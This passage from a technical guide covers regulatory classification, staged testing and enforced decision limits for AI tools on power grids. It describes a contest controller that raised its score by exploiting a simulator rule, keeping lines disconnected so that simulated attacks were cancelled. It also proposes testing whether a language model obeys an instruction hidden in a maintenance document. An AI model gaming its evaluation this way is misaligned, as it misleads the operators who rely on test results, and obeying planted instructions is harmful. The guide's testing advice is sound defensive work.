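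Utilities then sort the covered systems into high, medium and low impact, which determines the rules that apply to each. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the newest approved version of the standard, sets the criteria. A system at a transmission control centre that controls a 500,000-volt substation is high impact. A system that can disconnect 300 MW or more of customer load without an operator's action is at least medium impact. At a power plant of 1,500 MW or more, the medium category covers only shared systems that could affect at least 1,500 MW of generation within 15 minutes.

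The read-only assistant would probably fall outside these rules if engineers use it to plan work days ahead, because they can write the order themselves if it fails. It is less clear whether the rules would apply if operators use it during storms and carry out its drafts within minutes. If the assistant had a path to SCADA, it could open a transmission breaker in seconds, so the rules would almost certainly cover it. Even then, the high-impact category refers to systems "used by and located at" a control centre, a description that does not clearly fit a model in a vendor's cloud.

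An AI tool can also be dangerous without obviously failing the 15-minute test. A wrong line rating, for example, may have no effect for weeks. The standards also exclude most local distribution equipment and all gas pipelines. A utility should therefore use the CIP category to identify its legal duties, but still review tools that fall outside it.

NERC requires utilities to review their classifications at least once every 15 months and have a senior manager or delegate approve them. That interval is too long for AI tools whose connections can change within hours. The utility should do a new classification before installing the SCADA upgrade.

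### Controlled changes and models that keep changing

Approval applies to the tool that the reviewers examined, but AI vendors often update their models. NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the change-control standard in force in October 2026, aims to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to covered systems. According to *NERC CIP Regulatory Change Management for Utilities*, a summary by the software vendor Serviceaide, utilities must record an approved configuration, or baseline, for high- and medium-impact systems, authorise changes to it and monitor for unauthorised ones. They must update the baseline within 30 days of a change, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.3*. Auditors can also ask when the utility tested a change and how it limited any harm to live systems, according to *GCR_Workbook_Digital*, a compliance workbook.

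This process suits software that changes a few times a year. A vendor that updates a model every week can make four more changes before the utility has to record the first. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, its behaviour can change while everything installed at the utility stays the same. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's article, says that the CIP standards were not written for AI that learns or updates frequently, but that utilities must still document, test and approve each change.

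The next version, CIP-010-5, only partly solves the problem. FERC approved it and ten other revised standards on March 19, 2026, in Order No. 919, published as *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC designed the revisions to go beyond fixed baselines, because virtual computers can move between servers. One central requirement in NERC's *CIP-010-5* is to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". An update that causes the switching assistant to leave out the grounding step could kill someone, but it may not alter any cybersecurity control, so a utility can't assume that the new requirement covers it.

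Order No. 919 also contains an exception for systems that cannot meet a requirement, such as a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that utilities could use this exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and require reports. Products with sealed AI features could raise the same concern.

Utilities have until 2028 to prepare for the revised standards, although the exact effective date needs checking. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 1, but its formula, the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after May 26, 2026, seems to lead to July 1. Utilities can adopt the standards early, but not before late November 2026. CIP-002-8 can't take effect before the revised standards do.

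In the meantime, the simplest solution is to freeze the model. The contract can require the vendor to keep the approved version running and to give notice before replacing it, so that the utility can repeat its tests. However, the utility then waits longer for improvements and security fixes.

### Choosing safeguards by consequence

COGNITO helps a utility decide how much protection a tool needs. Jones and colleagues sort common uses of AI into four levels, from low to highest, by what could happen if the AI failed. The utility then scores its own project from 0 to 5 in nine categories: loss of service, outage duration, safety, equipment damage, privacy, loss of critical data, cost, reliability statistics and reputation. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high.

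The catalogue's ratings depend partly on how much time people have to check the software's output. Jones and colleagues rate software that plans switching sequences for scheduled work as low consequence because people have ample time to check it. They rate outage-management software as high, partly because errors in its switching sequences could damage equipment or endanger staff. The read-only assistant could belong at either level, depending on whether engineers use it for routine work or during a storm. The catalogue puts autonomous control in the highest level. The same entry also mentions language models that only recommend actions to operators, although its explanation concerns systems without human oversight.

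A more serious weakness is that adding the category scores together can hide a single grave danger. A tool that scores 5 for safety and 1 in every other category totals 13, which is low risk. Switching orders fit this pattern, since a mistake might kill a worker without causing a large outage. The workbook requires its deeper risk analysis only for medium and high scores, so a utility could skip it for such a tool. Even a tool that scores 5 for safety and 3 in every other category totals 29, which is only medium risk. A utility should set the risk level by the worst single score as well as the total, at least where lives are at stake.

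Once the level is clear, the utility chooses safeguards, with stricter ones for more serious consequences. Jones and colleagues pose questions instead of prescribing a checklist. Those on engineering controls ask whether:

- operators can take over without restarting the system;
- the system returns to a known safe state when an output is out of bounds or the model's confidence is too low;
- a critical function has a backup that doesn't share its weaknesses;
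- the choice between a local server and the cloud suits the possible consequences of a lost connection;
- operators have enough information to know when to distrust the output.

Useful controls for the read-only assistant might include showing the date of the network data on every draft, and using a conventional program to reject any order without a grounding step. If the assistant had access to SCADA, operators would also need a way to cancel waiting commands immediately, and a separate program would need to block unsafe ones. The workbook also covers operational controls, such as monitoring and incident response, and governance controls, such as vendor requirements and the authority to approve changes.

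### The owner and the decision

Every tool needs a named owner who answers for its use. Jones and colleagues treat unclear ownership of risk as a warning sign, and ask who can approve changes and who can shut the system down. The manager in charge of switching is already responsible for the crews' safety, and so is a better owner for the switching assistant than the IT project manager. The owner also needs a deputy on every shift with the authority to stop the tool.

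The reviewers can then approve the tool, approve it with conditions or refuse it. In Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, an online version of COGNITO, a utility can make an initial go or no-go decision after the risk analysis, before it spends time on detailed planning. The two versions of the switching assistant might lead to these findings:

| Question | Read-only access | Path to SCADA |
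|---|---|---|
| What can it change? | Draft documents | Breakers and switches |
| What if it stops? | Engineers write the orders | Operators must also find out which commands it has already sent |
| COGNITO level | Low for planned work; high during outages | Highest if it can act alone |
| CIP standards | Probably outside, if used for planned work | Almost certainly covered on the transmission network |
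| Decision | Approve with conditions | Refuse |

The read-only assistant would have to run on a frozen model and use its own login without write permission. A qualified engineer would have to check every draft, and staff could not use the assistant during storms. The utility would have to repeat the review before adding a connection, changing the model or using the tool for a new purpose.

The case for refusing the path to SCADA is strong. Language models can invent plausible but false information, and CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Choosing the order of steps in a switching operation is a safety decision. Requiring an operator to approve each command would reduce the risk, but the assistant would still have a route to live equipment, and saving a few minutes of typing is a small benefit by comparison.

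The upgrade would give the assistant current switch positions and let it enter commands, and the utility can consider the two separately. The switch positions would make the drafts safer, and the control network can send those positions out every few minutes without accepting anything in return. The utility could approve this one-way feed and refuse the assistant's ability to enter commands.

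## Testing in a sandbox and releasing in stages

An architecture review shows what an AI tool can access, but not whether its answers are right. The utility has to test those answers, first in a sandbox, where a mistake does no harm, and then in small steps on the live network.

A utility might use an AI tool to control the voltage on local distribution lines by switching capacitor banks, which raise the voltage when connected. The tool would make about 100 decisions a day and have to keep customers between 114 and 126 volts, the normal range in the United States. Conventional controllers already do this with fixed settings, but the utility would hope that the AI wastes less energy. A wrong decision could dim the lights or damage appliances on one street, and the same mistake on every line would affect the whole city.

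### Technical and regulatory sandboxes

"Sandbox" has two meanings. A technical sandbox is a test environment cut off from live equipment and customer accounts. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator relaxes certain rules for a trial, or supervises it closely, usually for a limited time and number of customers. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has run a regulatory sandbox. Such trials can involve real homes and equipment, so a regulator's permission doesn't remove the need to test in a technical sandbox first.

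In 2026, AI developers found that some supposedly isolated test environments were connected to real systems. A utility should therefore try to reach the internet, the control network and customer accounts from inside its own sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails. The sandbox also needs its own passwords, because a password copied from a live system could work on live equipment. CISA adds that utilities should avoid exposing live data in test systems, which often have weaker protection.

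### Six stages and their pass criteria

CISA recommends testing first on purpose-built systems, then on more realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then on the live network. Simple tests are useful early because staff can repeat them quickly. The guidance doesn't specify pass marks or who should approve each step, so the criteria below for the voltage tool are illustrative.

| Stage | Example of a pass criterion | Who signs |
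|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | On a year of data withheld from training, engineers judge its choices at least as good as the existing controllers' | The tool's owner and an engineer who didn't build it |
| Simulation | It keeps voltages within limits in every listed emergency, or returns control to the fixed settings | The engineer responsible for the network model and a senior operator |
| Hardware in the loop | Every command arrives in time, and the controller rejects invalid ones | The control engineer and the OT security manager |
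| Shadow mode | Over a full year, it recommends nothing unsafe, and engineers can explain each serious disagreement with the existing controllers | The control-room manager |
| Limited pilot | It causes no voltage violations, and operators can stop it in unannounced drills | The control-room manager and the safety manager |
| Full use | Monitoring and fallback work at each new site before the tool is switched on there | The executive responsible for grid operations |

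The utility should write these criteria down before testing begins, or it will face pressure to lower them once the results are in. A vendor can supply evidence, but its staff shouldn't sign off.

Utilities also need safety criteria that are separate from their criteria for business benefits. CISA gives a fictional example of a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Such a tool could meet both targets and still miss a failure that destroys a generator.

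### Replaying past data

In a replay, engineers feed the tool recorded measurements and compare its choices with what the existing controllers did. They can test a year of operation in hours and reject a bad tool before spending much time or money on it. The recordings must not have been used to develop the tool, since a model can do well on its training data by reproducing details that won't recur.

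A replay can't show the consequences of the tool's own actions. If the tool would have connected a capacitor bank at 2 p.m. and the real controller didn't, every later measurement comes from a network where the bank stayed off. The tool's next decision is then based on conditions that its earlier action would have changed.

### Simulation on a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model kept close to the real network's state. Engineers can use it to calculate what an action would do and to simulate emergencies that nobody would stage on a live grid. In POWER Magazine, Bordine recommends starting AI pilots on a twin with no physical connection to the grid.

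But a twin can only reveal problems that its builders included. A twin of the gas mains in the Merrimack Valley would have missed the cause of the 2018 explosions unless it recorded which pipe each sensing line measured. Engineers should therefore check the twin before using it to check the AI, by feeding it the conditions that preceded a past disturbance and comparing its result with what happened.

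The best-documented simulated tests of grid software are the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests, created by the French transmission operator RTE. Many contestants used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that such software has to train on a simulated network because it can't train on a physical one. The first contest, in 2019, used a network with 20 lines and five generators. By 2020 the network had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

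A later contest that year attracted more than 300 participants. Each controller had to run a grid through 24 separate weeks, two from each month, in five-minute steps, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). A week ended early if any customer lost supply. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, and in the other the share of renewable energy varied. A controller scored 0 if it did no better than one that took no action, 80 if it completed a week, and up to 100 if it also cut costs.

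A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. Marot and colleagues call some of its moves "seemingly super-human". Even so, nine of the 24 weeks in the first track went unfinished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was higher. Seven went unfinished in the second track, all with high shares of renewable energy. The average scores alone don't show this pattern. Another team's score fell by 10 points between the practice data and the final test because the team had fitted its software too closely to the practice weeks.

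The ten best teams in each track all had their software simulate an action before taking it, so none relied on the learned model alone. A utility could require the same check in a live tool if the simulation is fast enough.

### When a controller exploits the simulator

The 2026 contest used a larger grid, with 186 lines and 62 generators. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that its controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. The controller used optimisation and short simulations, without any learned decision rule. The researchers also tried learned components but found no benefit they could distinguish from chance.

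Part of the controller's success came from a rule of the contest. The simulator divided the grid into three regions and picked certain lines in each as possible targets. If any target line in a region was already out of service, the simulator cancelled the next attack there. The controller therefore tried to keep one target line disconnected in each region.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran the controller on 764 practice weeks with and without this trick. With it, the controller faced 62 attacks and completed 706 weeks, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed weeks without it. They disclose all this and say that the attack counts measure the controller's exposure to attacks, not how well it withstands them. On a real grid, disconnecting healthy lines would use up spare capacity that the N-1 rule relies on, and an attacker could choose another line.

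A utility should therefore look at how a tool achieved its score, and ask experienced operators to review any behaviour they find odd. It should also check that the software runs the same way in the test environment as it will in live operation. On the contest's platform, one of the controller's calculations kept using the original network layout after the layout had changed, although the same code had used the current layout on the team's own computers.

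More recent benchmarks address other gaps. *RL2Grid* (2025), designed with major transmission operators, covers more varied tasks and lists hard physical limits and long-term goals among the unsolved problems. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) tests several controllers on one grid, because earlier work had mostly tested one at a time. High scores may not be enough for use in a control room. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that operators must also be able to audit a controller's recommendations.

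### Testing with people in a simulated control room

The contests scored software running alone, but many utility tools will advise a person. An operator training simulator connects the network model to realistic screens and alarms, so a utility can see whether operators understand the advice, notice errors and still have time for their other work.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, has two control rooms for this kind of work. They use industry software and real utility data, according to PNNL's *Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center*. On May 7, 2026, PNNL launched EVE@PNNL, a programme that will start in these rooms and let grid operators try AI tools "without real-world consequences" (PNNL, 2026).

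On July 27, PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. PNNL's grid experts will develop and evaluate AI systems with Amazon and test them in the simulated control rooms, using a secure Amazon cloud environment. Possible uses include choosing which lines to shut off during a wildfire, keeping power flowing in a hurricane and responding to an attack. The systems combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of the physics of the grid, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. PNNL hopes this will reduce language models' false answers.

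The announcement gave aims but no results or pass marks. It supports the choice of test method but doesn't yet show that the tools work. PNNL wants to reduce the burden on operators, but faster decisions alone would be a poor measure of success. A trial would be more useful if testers planted wrong recommendations and reported how often operators rejected them.

### Connecting real controllers

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real devices to a simulated network. For the voltage tool, engineers would place a capacitor controller on a bench and send it simulated voltages. The AI would send commands to the controller, and the simulator would calculate how each command affected the network.

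Testing with a physical controller can expose faults that a purely digital test might miss. The controller may ignore a second command that arrives too soon, or read a voltage in different units. A message may take four seconds over the radio link when the digital twin included no delay. CISA says that simulated controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't need modelling, but the utility should still test the exact device model it plans to use.

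A controller has to make decisions fast enough for its task. The one built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. Those times are easily short enough for a contest with five-minute steps, but ten seconds could be too long in a grid collapse like the Iberian one.

A test bench with three controllers can't reproduce the traffic from hundreds of them sharing a radio network, and it still relies on simulated power lines. A tool that only produces a report for engineers can skip bench testing.

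### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool receives live data, but the utility records its outputs without using them. The voltage tool would make its 100 decisions a day while the old controllers kept operating the equipment. This tests the real data feeds, with their delays and gaps, under current conditions.

Engineers then review the cases where the tool and the existing controllers disagreed. They also need to look for events that both missed, because two systems can agree and be wrong. Checking a sample of the cases where they agreed, by hand or with a detailed simulation, can reveal some of these missed events. Operators shouldn't see the tool's outputs during the trial, because they may start to act on them.

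For tools that raise alarms, CISA advises comparing false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose 10 of a utility's 10,000 transformers are about to fail. A tool that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones would raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong.

Like replay, shadow mode can't show how the network would respond to the tool's choices, because those choices never affect it. It also can't show how operators will behave once they depend on the tool.

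### A limited pilot, then full use

In a pilot, the tool's commands affect real equipment in a small area. The utility might begin with two distribution lines that serve no hospital, and require an operator to approve each command. If that goes well, the utility could let the tool act alone on those lines during the day, when staff are available to intervene. The existing controllers should remain ready to take over. The section on decision limits covers what happens when staff stop a live tool.

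An AI system that works on two lines may not work on 200. In RAND's simulation, too, AI helped when a few players used it but became risky when many did. The utility should therefore extend the system to more lines in steps and pause after each step, especially where neighbouring lines affect one another.

Some tools are already in daily use. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes one at the California ISO, the state's main grid operator. Each night, AI agents analyse more than 500 requests to take power plants and lines out of service. The analysis takes under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro, who wrote the paper, is an executive at OATI, a software company that helped build the system and sells it. The published results cover speed and convenience but not the rate of missed problems, which another utility would most need to know.

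GridOptions, a control-room tool, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI tools of its kind in a control room, with operators in full control. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), results from the tool show that even simple changes to how lines connect at substations could reduce congestion by 10–20%. These results suggest its advice is valuable, but they don't justify letting it act without an operator.

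### Why 3,000 clean tests prove little

Suppose the voltage tool passes 3,000 tests without an error. It may still make dozens of errors a year.

If the tool fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without an error, the bound is 0.1%. At 100 decisions a day, or 36,500 a year, an error rate within that bound could mean up to about 36 errors a year.

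| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Errors this allows per year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 365 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36 |
| 36,500 (one year of decisions) | 0.008% | 3 |
| 109,500 (three years of decisions) | 0.003% | 1 |

The true error rate may be lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't distinguish a perfect tool from one that errs 30 times a year. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 58 errors a year.

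The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Successive readings from one calm afternoon are nearly the same test repeated, so 3,000 of them may be worth only a few independent tests. Rare conditions are a bigger problem. If storms account for 1% of decisions, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 storm cases. If none of them produces an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10% for storms, compared with 0.1% overall, so all 36 errors could occur on the same night.

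More testing helps, but utilities cannot wait decades to observe rare events. They have to search deliberately for failures and limit the harm that an undetected fault could do.

### Test cases that look for failure

Engineers can use a random sample of cases to estimate how often a tool fails. They also need to choose difficult cases to learn how it fails, but they should leave those results out of the 3/*n* calculation. CISA notes that safety-related "edge cases" are hard to capture in industrial data and that operators' expertise is necessary. The operators who worked through the worst storms should help write the tests.

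Storms combine problems that ordinary data shows separately: several faults at once, lost communications, and crews switching equipment by hand. For a gas tool, the equivalent might be the coldest morning in 20 years with one compressor out of service. Ordinary days can also make a tool that does nothing look good. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* notes that learned controllers often settle on doing nothing because the normal network layout usually works well enough.

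Sensors fail in many ways, and missing or wrong data is common on real networks, as *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) points out. A test should include missing readings, late readings and readings with the wrong sign. It should also freeze a sensor's reading at its last plausible value, as happened on FirstEnergy's charts in 2003. If the voltage tool keeps receiving a reading of 120 volts while the real voltage climbs, it should detect the disagreement with nearby sensors and return control to the fixed settings.

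Network layouts change whenever crews take a line out of service or connect a new neighbourhood, and a model may have learned patterns that hold only for the old layout. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes GENCO, an AI model that calculates power flows. Researchers tested it with up to 20 components out of service, and its results fitted the laws of physics about three times better than those of a standard simplified method. But accuracy on an entirely unfamiliar network without further training remains an open problem, so a vendor's good results at another utility are weak evidence that its model will work at this one.

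Hostile inputs need separate tests because attackers look for cases that rarely occur by chance. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* warns that changes too small for a person to notice can mislead a model. For the voltage tool, testers could alter several readings slightly, keeping each within its normal range, and see whether the tool switches the wrong way. For a language model, they could hide an instruction in a maintenance document and check whether the model follows it.

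### Monitoring for drift

A tool that passed every stage can still lose accuracy as conditions change, which is called drift. For example, rooftop solar panels may raise the midday voltage on a line where it used to fall, or a new data centre may change the pattern of demand.

Staff can monitor the tool's inputs, outputs and accuracy. Unfamiliar inputs give the earliest warning, though the tool may handle them well. For outputs, CISA suggests statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that flags values outside their usual range. Accuracy is the most direct measure but can take time to establish. The utility learns within minutes whether the voltage tool kept customers' voltage within limits, but a model that inspects photographs of poles may be wrong about a pole for years before it falls. Crews should therefore regularly inspect a random sample of poles, including ones the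 model passed.

CISA also recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For example, if a demand forecast had an average error of 2% when the utility approved it, an engineer might investigate at 3%, and the utility might return to its old forecast at 5%. The utility has to choose these numbers in advance and make sure alerts reach someone with the authority to act.

Drift can be harder to see after full deployment because the tool affects the measurements that staff use to judge it. If operators correct its mistakes without recording them, the network's performance will also make the tool look better than it is. The utility can keep a few comparable lines on the old controllers as a baseline and record every manual correction.

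### When a changed model needs a new test

CISA advises utilities to keep refining models with new data. A utility can do this without letting a live model retrain itself, by retraining a copy, testing it and releasing it as a new version. According to Khuhro, the California ISO and similar organisations use operators' feedback to guide improvements, but they don't update models blindly in real time because control rooms need reproducible results.

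The amount of retesting should depend on the change:

- After retraining or a vendor's update, repeat the replay and simulation, then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one.
- After a change to a controller, sensor or communications link, repeat the hardware test as well.
- After a major change to the network, update the twin and repeat the simulation, even if the model is the same.
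- Before giving the tool a new task or more authority, repeat the architecture review and every relevant stage.

Engineers should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine each case where the results differ, because a higher total score can hide new failures. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues added one optimisation component to their controller, it completed 43 practice weeks that it had previously failed, but failed 19 that it had previously completed. If conditions in one of those 19 weeks resembled a utility's most dangerous storm, the new version could be worse for that utility despite its higher score.

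A small retest can also mislead. The same team's controller could replace some of its settings if an alternative did significantly better on ten weeks of data. In the validation phase, an alternative scored 16.5 points higher than the original and replaced it. But over the 208 validation weeks, the score rose by only 0.78 points, which could have been due to chance. When the controller repeated the comparison in the final phase, the same alternative scored 4.2 points below the original.

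## Setting limits on what AI may decide alone

Even thorough testing misses some errors, so a utility also has to limit the harm those errors could do. A decision limit is a stated and enforced boundary on what an AI tool may do on its own. The utility should set limits for each action rather than for the whole tool, because software that can safely switch equipment on one street may be too risky to put in charge of a substation.

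### Five questions about each action

Five questions help a utility decide how much freedom to allow:

- How bad is the worst plausible outcome? An unnecessary work order wastes a crew's morning, while a wrong switching step can kill someone.
- Can staff undo it? An operator can often reclose a switch in seconds. After a gas shutdown, technicians may have to visit every building before the supply returns.
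- How many customers or devices can one error affect? A clerk who misreads a rule gets one account wrong at a time, but software can apply the same mistake to 200,000 accounts overnight.
- Will anyone notice? Customers soon report a power cut, but a wrong line rating can stay hidden for weeks.
- How long is there to act before the damage is done?

Averaging the answers would be a mistake for the same reason that adding up COGNITO's scores is. If a chatbot tells a customer to ignore a smell of gas, the message affects one household and changes no equipment, but it could cause a death and nobody can unsend it. Those two risks are enough reason not to let the chatbot decide, even if the answers to the other questions are favorable.

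### The time-budget test

The last question has a more exact form. A person can be in the loop only if:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to damage

Suppose an overloaded line will sag into a tree in 20 minutes. An operator needs one minute to see the alarm, five to find the cause, four to choose a response and three to carry it out. These steps take 13 minutes, leaving seven to spare. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout took less than half a minute, which was too short for a person to approve a response.

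A failure in any one part can use up all the available time. FirstEnergy's operators ran out of time in 2003 because they didn't detect the problem, while the Merrimack Valley controller had to wait for field staff to act. A utility should therefore measure these times in drills on a busy shift and plan for the slow results, not the average. Workload matters too, because a tool that sends 30 requests an hour, each taking three minutes to review, gives the operator 90 minutes of work every hour.

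The test also applies when a person is on the loop, watching software that acts by itself. The time to damage is then measured from the software's mistake, and the person has to notice and reverse the mistake before it does harm. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

When there is too little time for a person to decide, a utility has alternatives to letting AI decide. CISA warns that AI may also be too slow for the strict timing that some equipment needs, and a conventional relay may be faster and more predictable. The utility can also give people more time by keeping more spare capacity on the network, or by having operators approve a plan in the morning that simple automation will carry out if a particular line fails that afternoon.

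Passing the test shows that a person has time to review an action, but the reviewer may still miss errors. The next section covers this problem.

### The levels-of-automation scale

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are broad categories. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Engineers still use a ten-level scale that originated in this work. The table groups the scale's levels and matches them to the terms used here.

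| Level | What the computer does | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | No automation |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one | Advisory AI |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time | Human on the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Human on the loop |
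| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked (8) or if it judges this necessary (9) | Little effective oversight |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No oversight |

Level 5 and level 6 tools are easy to confuse on a screen because both show the operator a proposed action and a button. But if the operator is on the phone to a crew and doesn't respond, a level 5 tool does nothing, while a level 6 tool carries out the action. A vendor could describe either one as having "operator approval", so the utility should ask what the tool does when the operator doesn't respond.

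In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Software that restores power after a fault might find the damaged section by itself but wait for approval before moving any switches.

The scale is good for recording a permission but less useful for predicting how well people and software will work together. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they call the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating. A utility can't assume that moving a tool from level 6 to level 5 will make it safer by any particular amount.

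### Enforcing limits outside the model

As the architecture review showed, telling a model not to do something is not a reliable limit. A separate program should check each command and block any that breaks the rules.

The simplest rule is a list of permitted actions. The voltage tool from the previous section might be allowed to connect or disconnect 12 named capacitor banks and nothing else. A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because someone has to think of every dangerous command in advance.

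Permitted actions can still do damage if they are too large or too fast. Suppose a tool controls electric-vehicle charging on a line with 3 MW of spare capacity, and operators need ten minutes to notice a mistake and stop it. If the tool can add 0.5 MW per minute, it could add 5 MW in that time and overload the line. At 0.3 MW per minute, it could add 3 MW, which would use all the spare capacity. The utility should set a lower rate to leave some margin, and also cap the total in case operators take longer than expected. There is some support for such caps in RAND's simulation, where limiting AI users to small changes prevented the drop in performance.

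For other tools, the cap can be on how many accounts or devices they affect. A billing agent might have to stop after changing 20 accounts in a day. The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, or ten copies could change 200 accounts a day.

An interlock blocks an action while a particular condition holds. For example, one could stop the voltage tool from reconnecting a capacitor bank until five minutes after disconnecting it, so the stored charge can drain. Another could block any command that would put voltage on a line where a crew is working.

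A physics check calculates the effect of a command before releasing it. Suppose the three 400 MW lines from the earlier example are carrying 800 MW between them, and a tool requests to disconnect one for maintenance. The other two could carry exactly that load, so an overload check alone would allow the command. A check of the N-1 rule would block it, because losing another line would overload the last one. The check should not share a network database with the AI tool, because one wrong line rating could then cause errors in both.

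*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation (ISA), describes how engineers previously used this approach for certain extremely high-impact digital systems whose code was too complex to verify completely. They surrounded the controller with a simpler logic device that they could test in full. The controller could then use all its features within limits that the simpler device enforced.

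The same arrangement could work for an AI tool, since engineers may be able to verify a few hundred lines of limit-checking code even if they can't verify the model. But the outer device blocks only dangers its designers anticipated. CISA suggests adding points at which a person must step in when AI is changing control logic. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger this step.

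### Why a model's confidence needs calibration

A tool can also pass a decision to a person when its confidence is low. Many models give a confidence score with each answer, and a utility might let the tool act alone when the score is above 95% and send other decisions to an operator. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 95% are right about 95% of the time.

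Suppose engineers check 1,000 decisions that the model scored at 95% confidence. About 950 should be right. If only 820 are, the model is overconfident, and the utility would get 180 errors where it expected 50. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with actual results on data that the model didn't train on. In this case, they would treat a score of 95% as 82%.

The threshold should depend on what an error costs. If a wrong action costs $20,000 and asking an operator costs $50, letting the tool act alone saves money only when the chance of error is below 50 ÷ 20,000, or 0.25%, so the tool would need a calibrated confidence above 99.75%. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, showing that the error rate is that low would take about 1,200 independent decisions at that confidence level, all correct. This calculation makes sense for wasted crew visits but not for actions that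 could kill someone.

Confidence scores that are calibrated over a whole year may still be far too high during storms, and drift can make them inaccurate later. When a language model writes "I am 95% sure," that number is just generated text, and the utility has to check it against results like any other score. Models can also give very high scores in conditions missing from their training data. A separate program should therefore escalate any case with unfamiliar inputs, such as a temperature lower than any in the training data, whatever the model's score.

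Escalation also needs a safe default. If the voltage tool escalates a decision and no one replies within five minutes, the existing controllers should take over.

### Relays already act without people

The strongest objection to human approval is that the grid already relies on automatic action. Examples include protective relays, fault-isolation software and automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency falls below a set value. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter from the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something a person used to do. Relays and AI both fit this definition, so trusting one and restricting the other can seem inconsistent.

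But engineers have reasons to trust relays. A relay's logic is fixed, so they can calculate from its settings exactly when it should trip. Its scope is also narrow, and its main failures are well known. It may trip when it shouldn't or fail to trip when it should, and a backup relay can cover the second case.

A learned model can acquire some of these properties. The utility can fix the model's logic by freezing it, and narrow its scope with a list of permitted actions. Knowing its failure modes is much harder. A model that inspects photographs might miss a cracked pole because of an unusual shadow, and no engineer could list every such case in advance. External limits help because they can make the worst consequence of an error predictable even when its cause isn't.

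The nuclear industry offers a closer precedent. In the 1990s, US nuclear plants used circuit boards that could shut down a reactor from full power without an operator, and engineers rigorously tested the boards' logic. Software later replaced many of these boards. It was much longer than 20,000 lines, which some experts consider the limit for formal methods, or mathematical proof that a program behaves as designed. According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, many of the companies' licence applications discussed using performance tests instead, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then approved the upgrades.

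Regulators have accepted automatic safety systems without complete proof. They might approve a learned model with one narrow task in a similar way, although thousands of tests without a failure can still miss rare errors. Fixed automation has limits too, since automatic load shedding couldn't stop the Iberian collapse. The precedent supports automatic action for narrow, well-understood tasks, but not giving a general-purpose AI agent access to breakers.

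### The ISA's bright-line criteria

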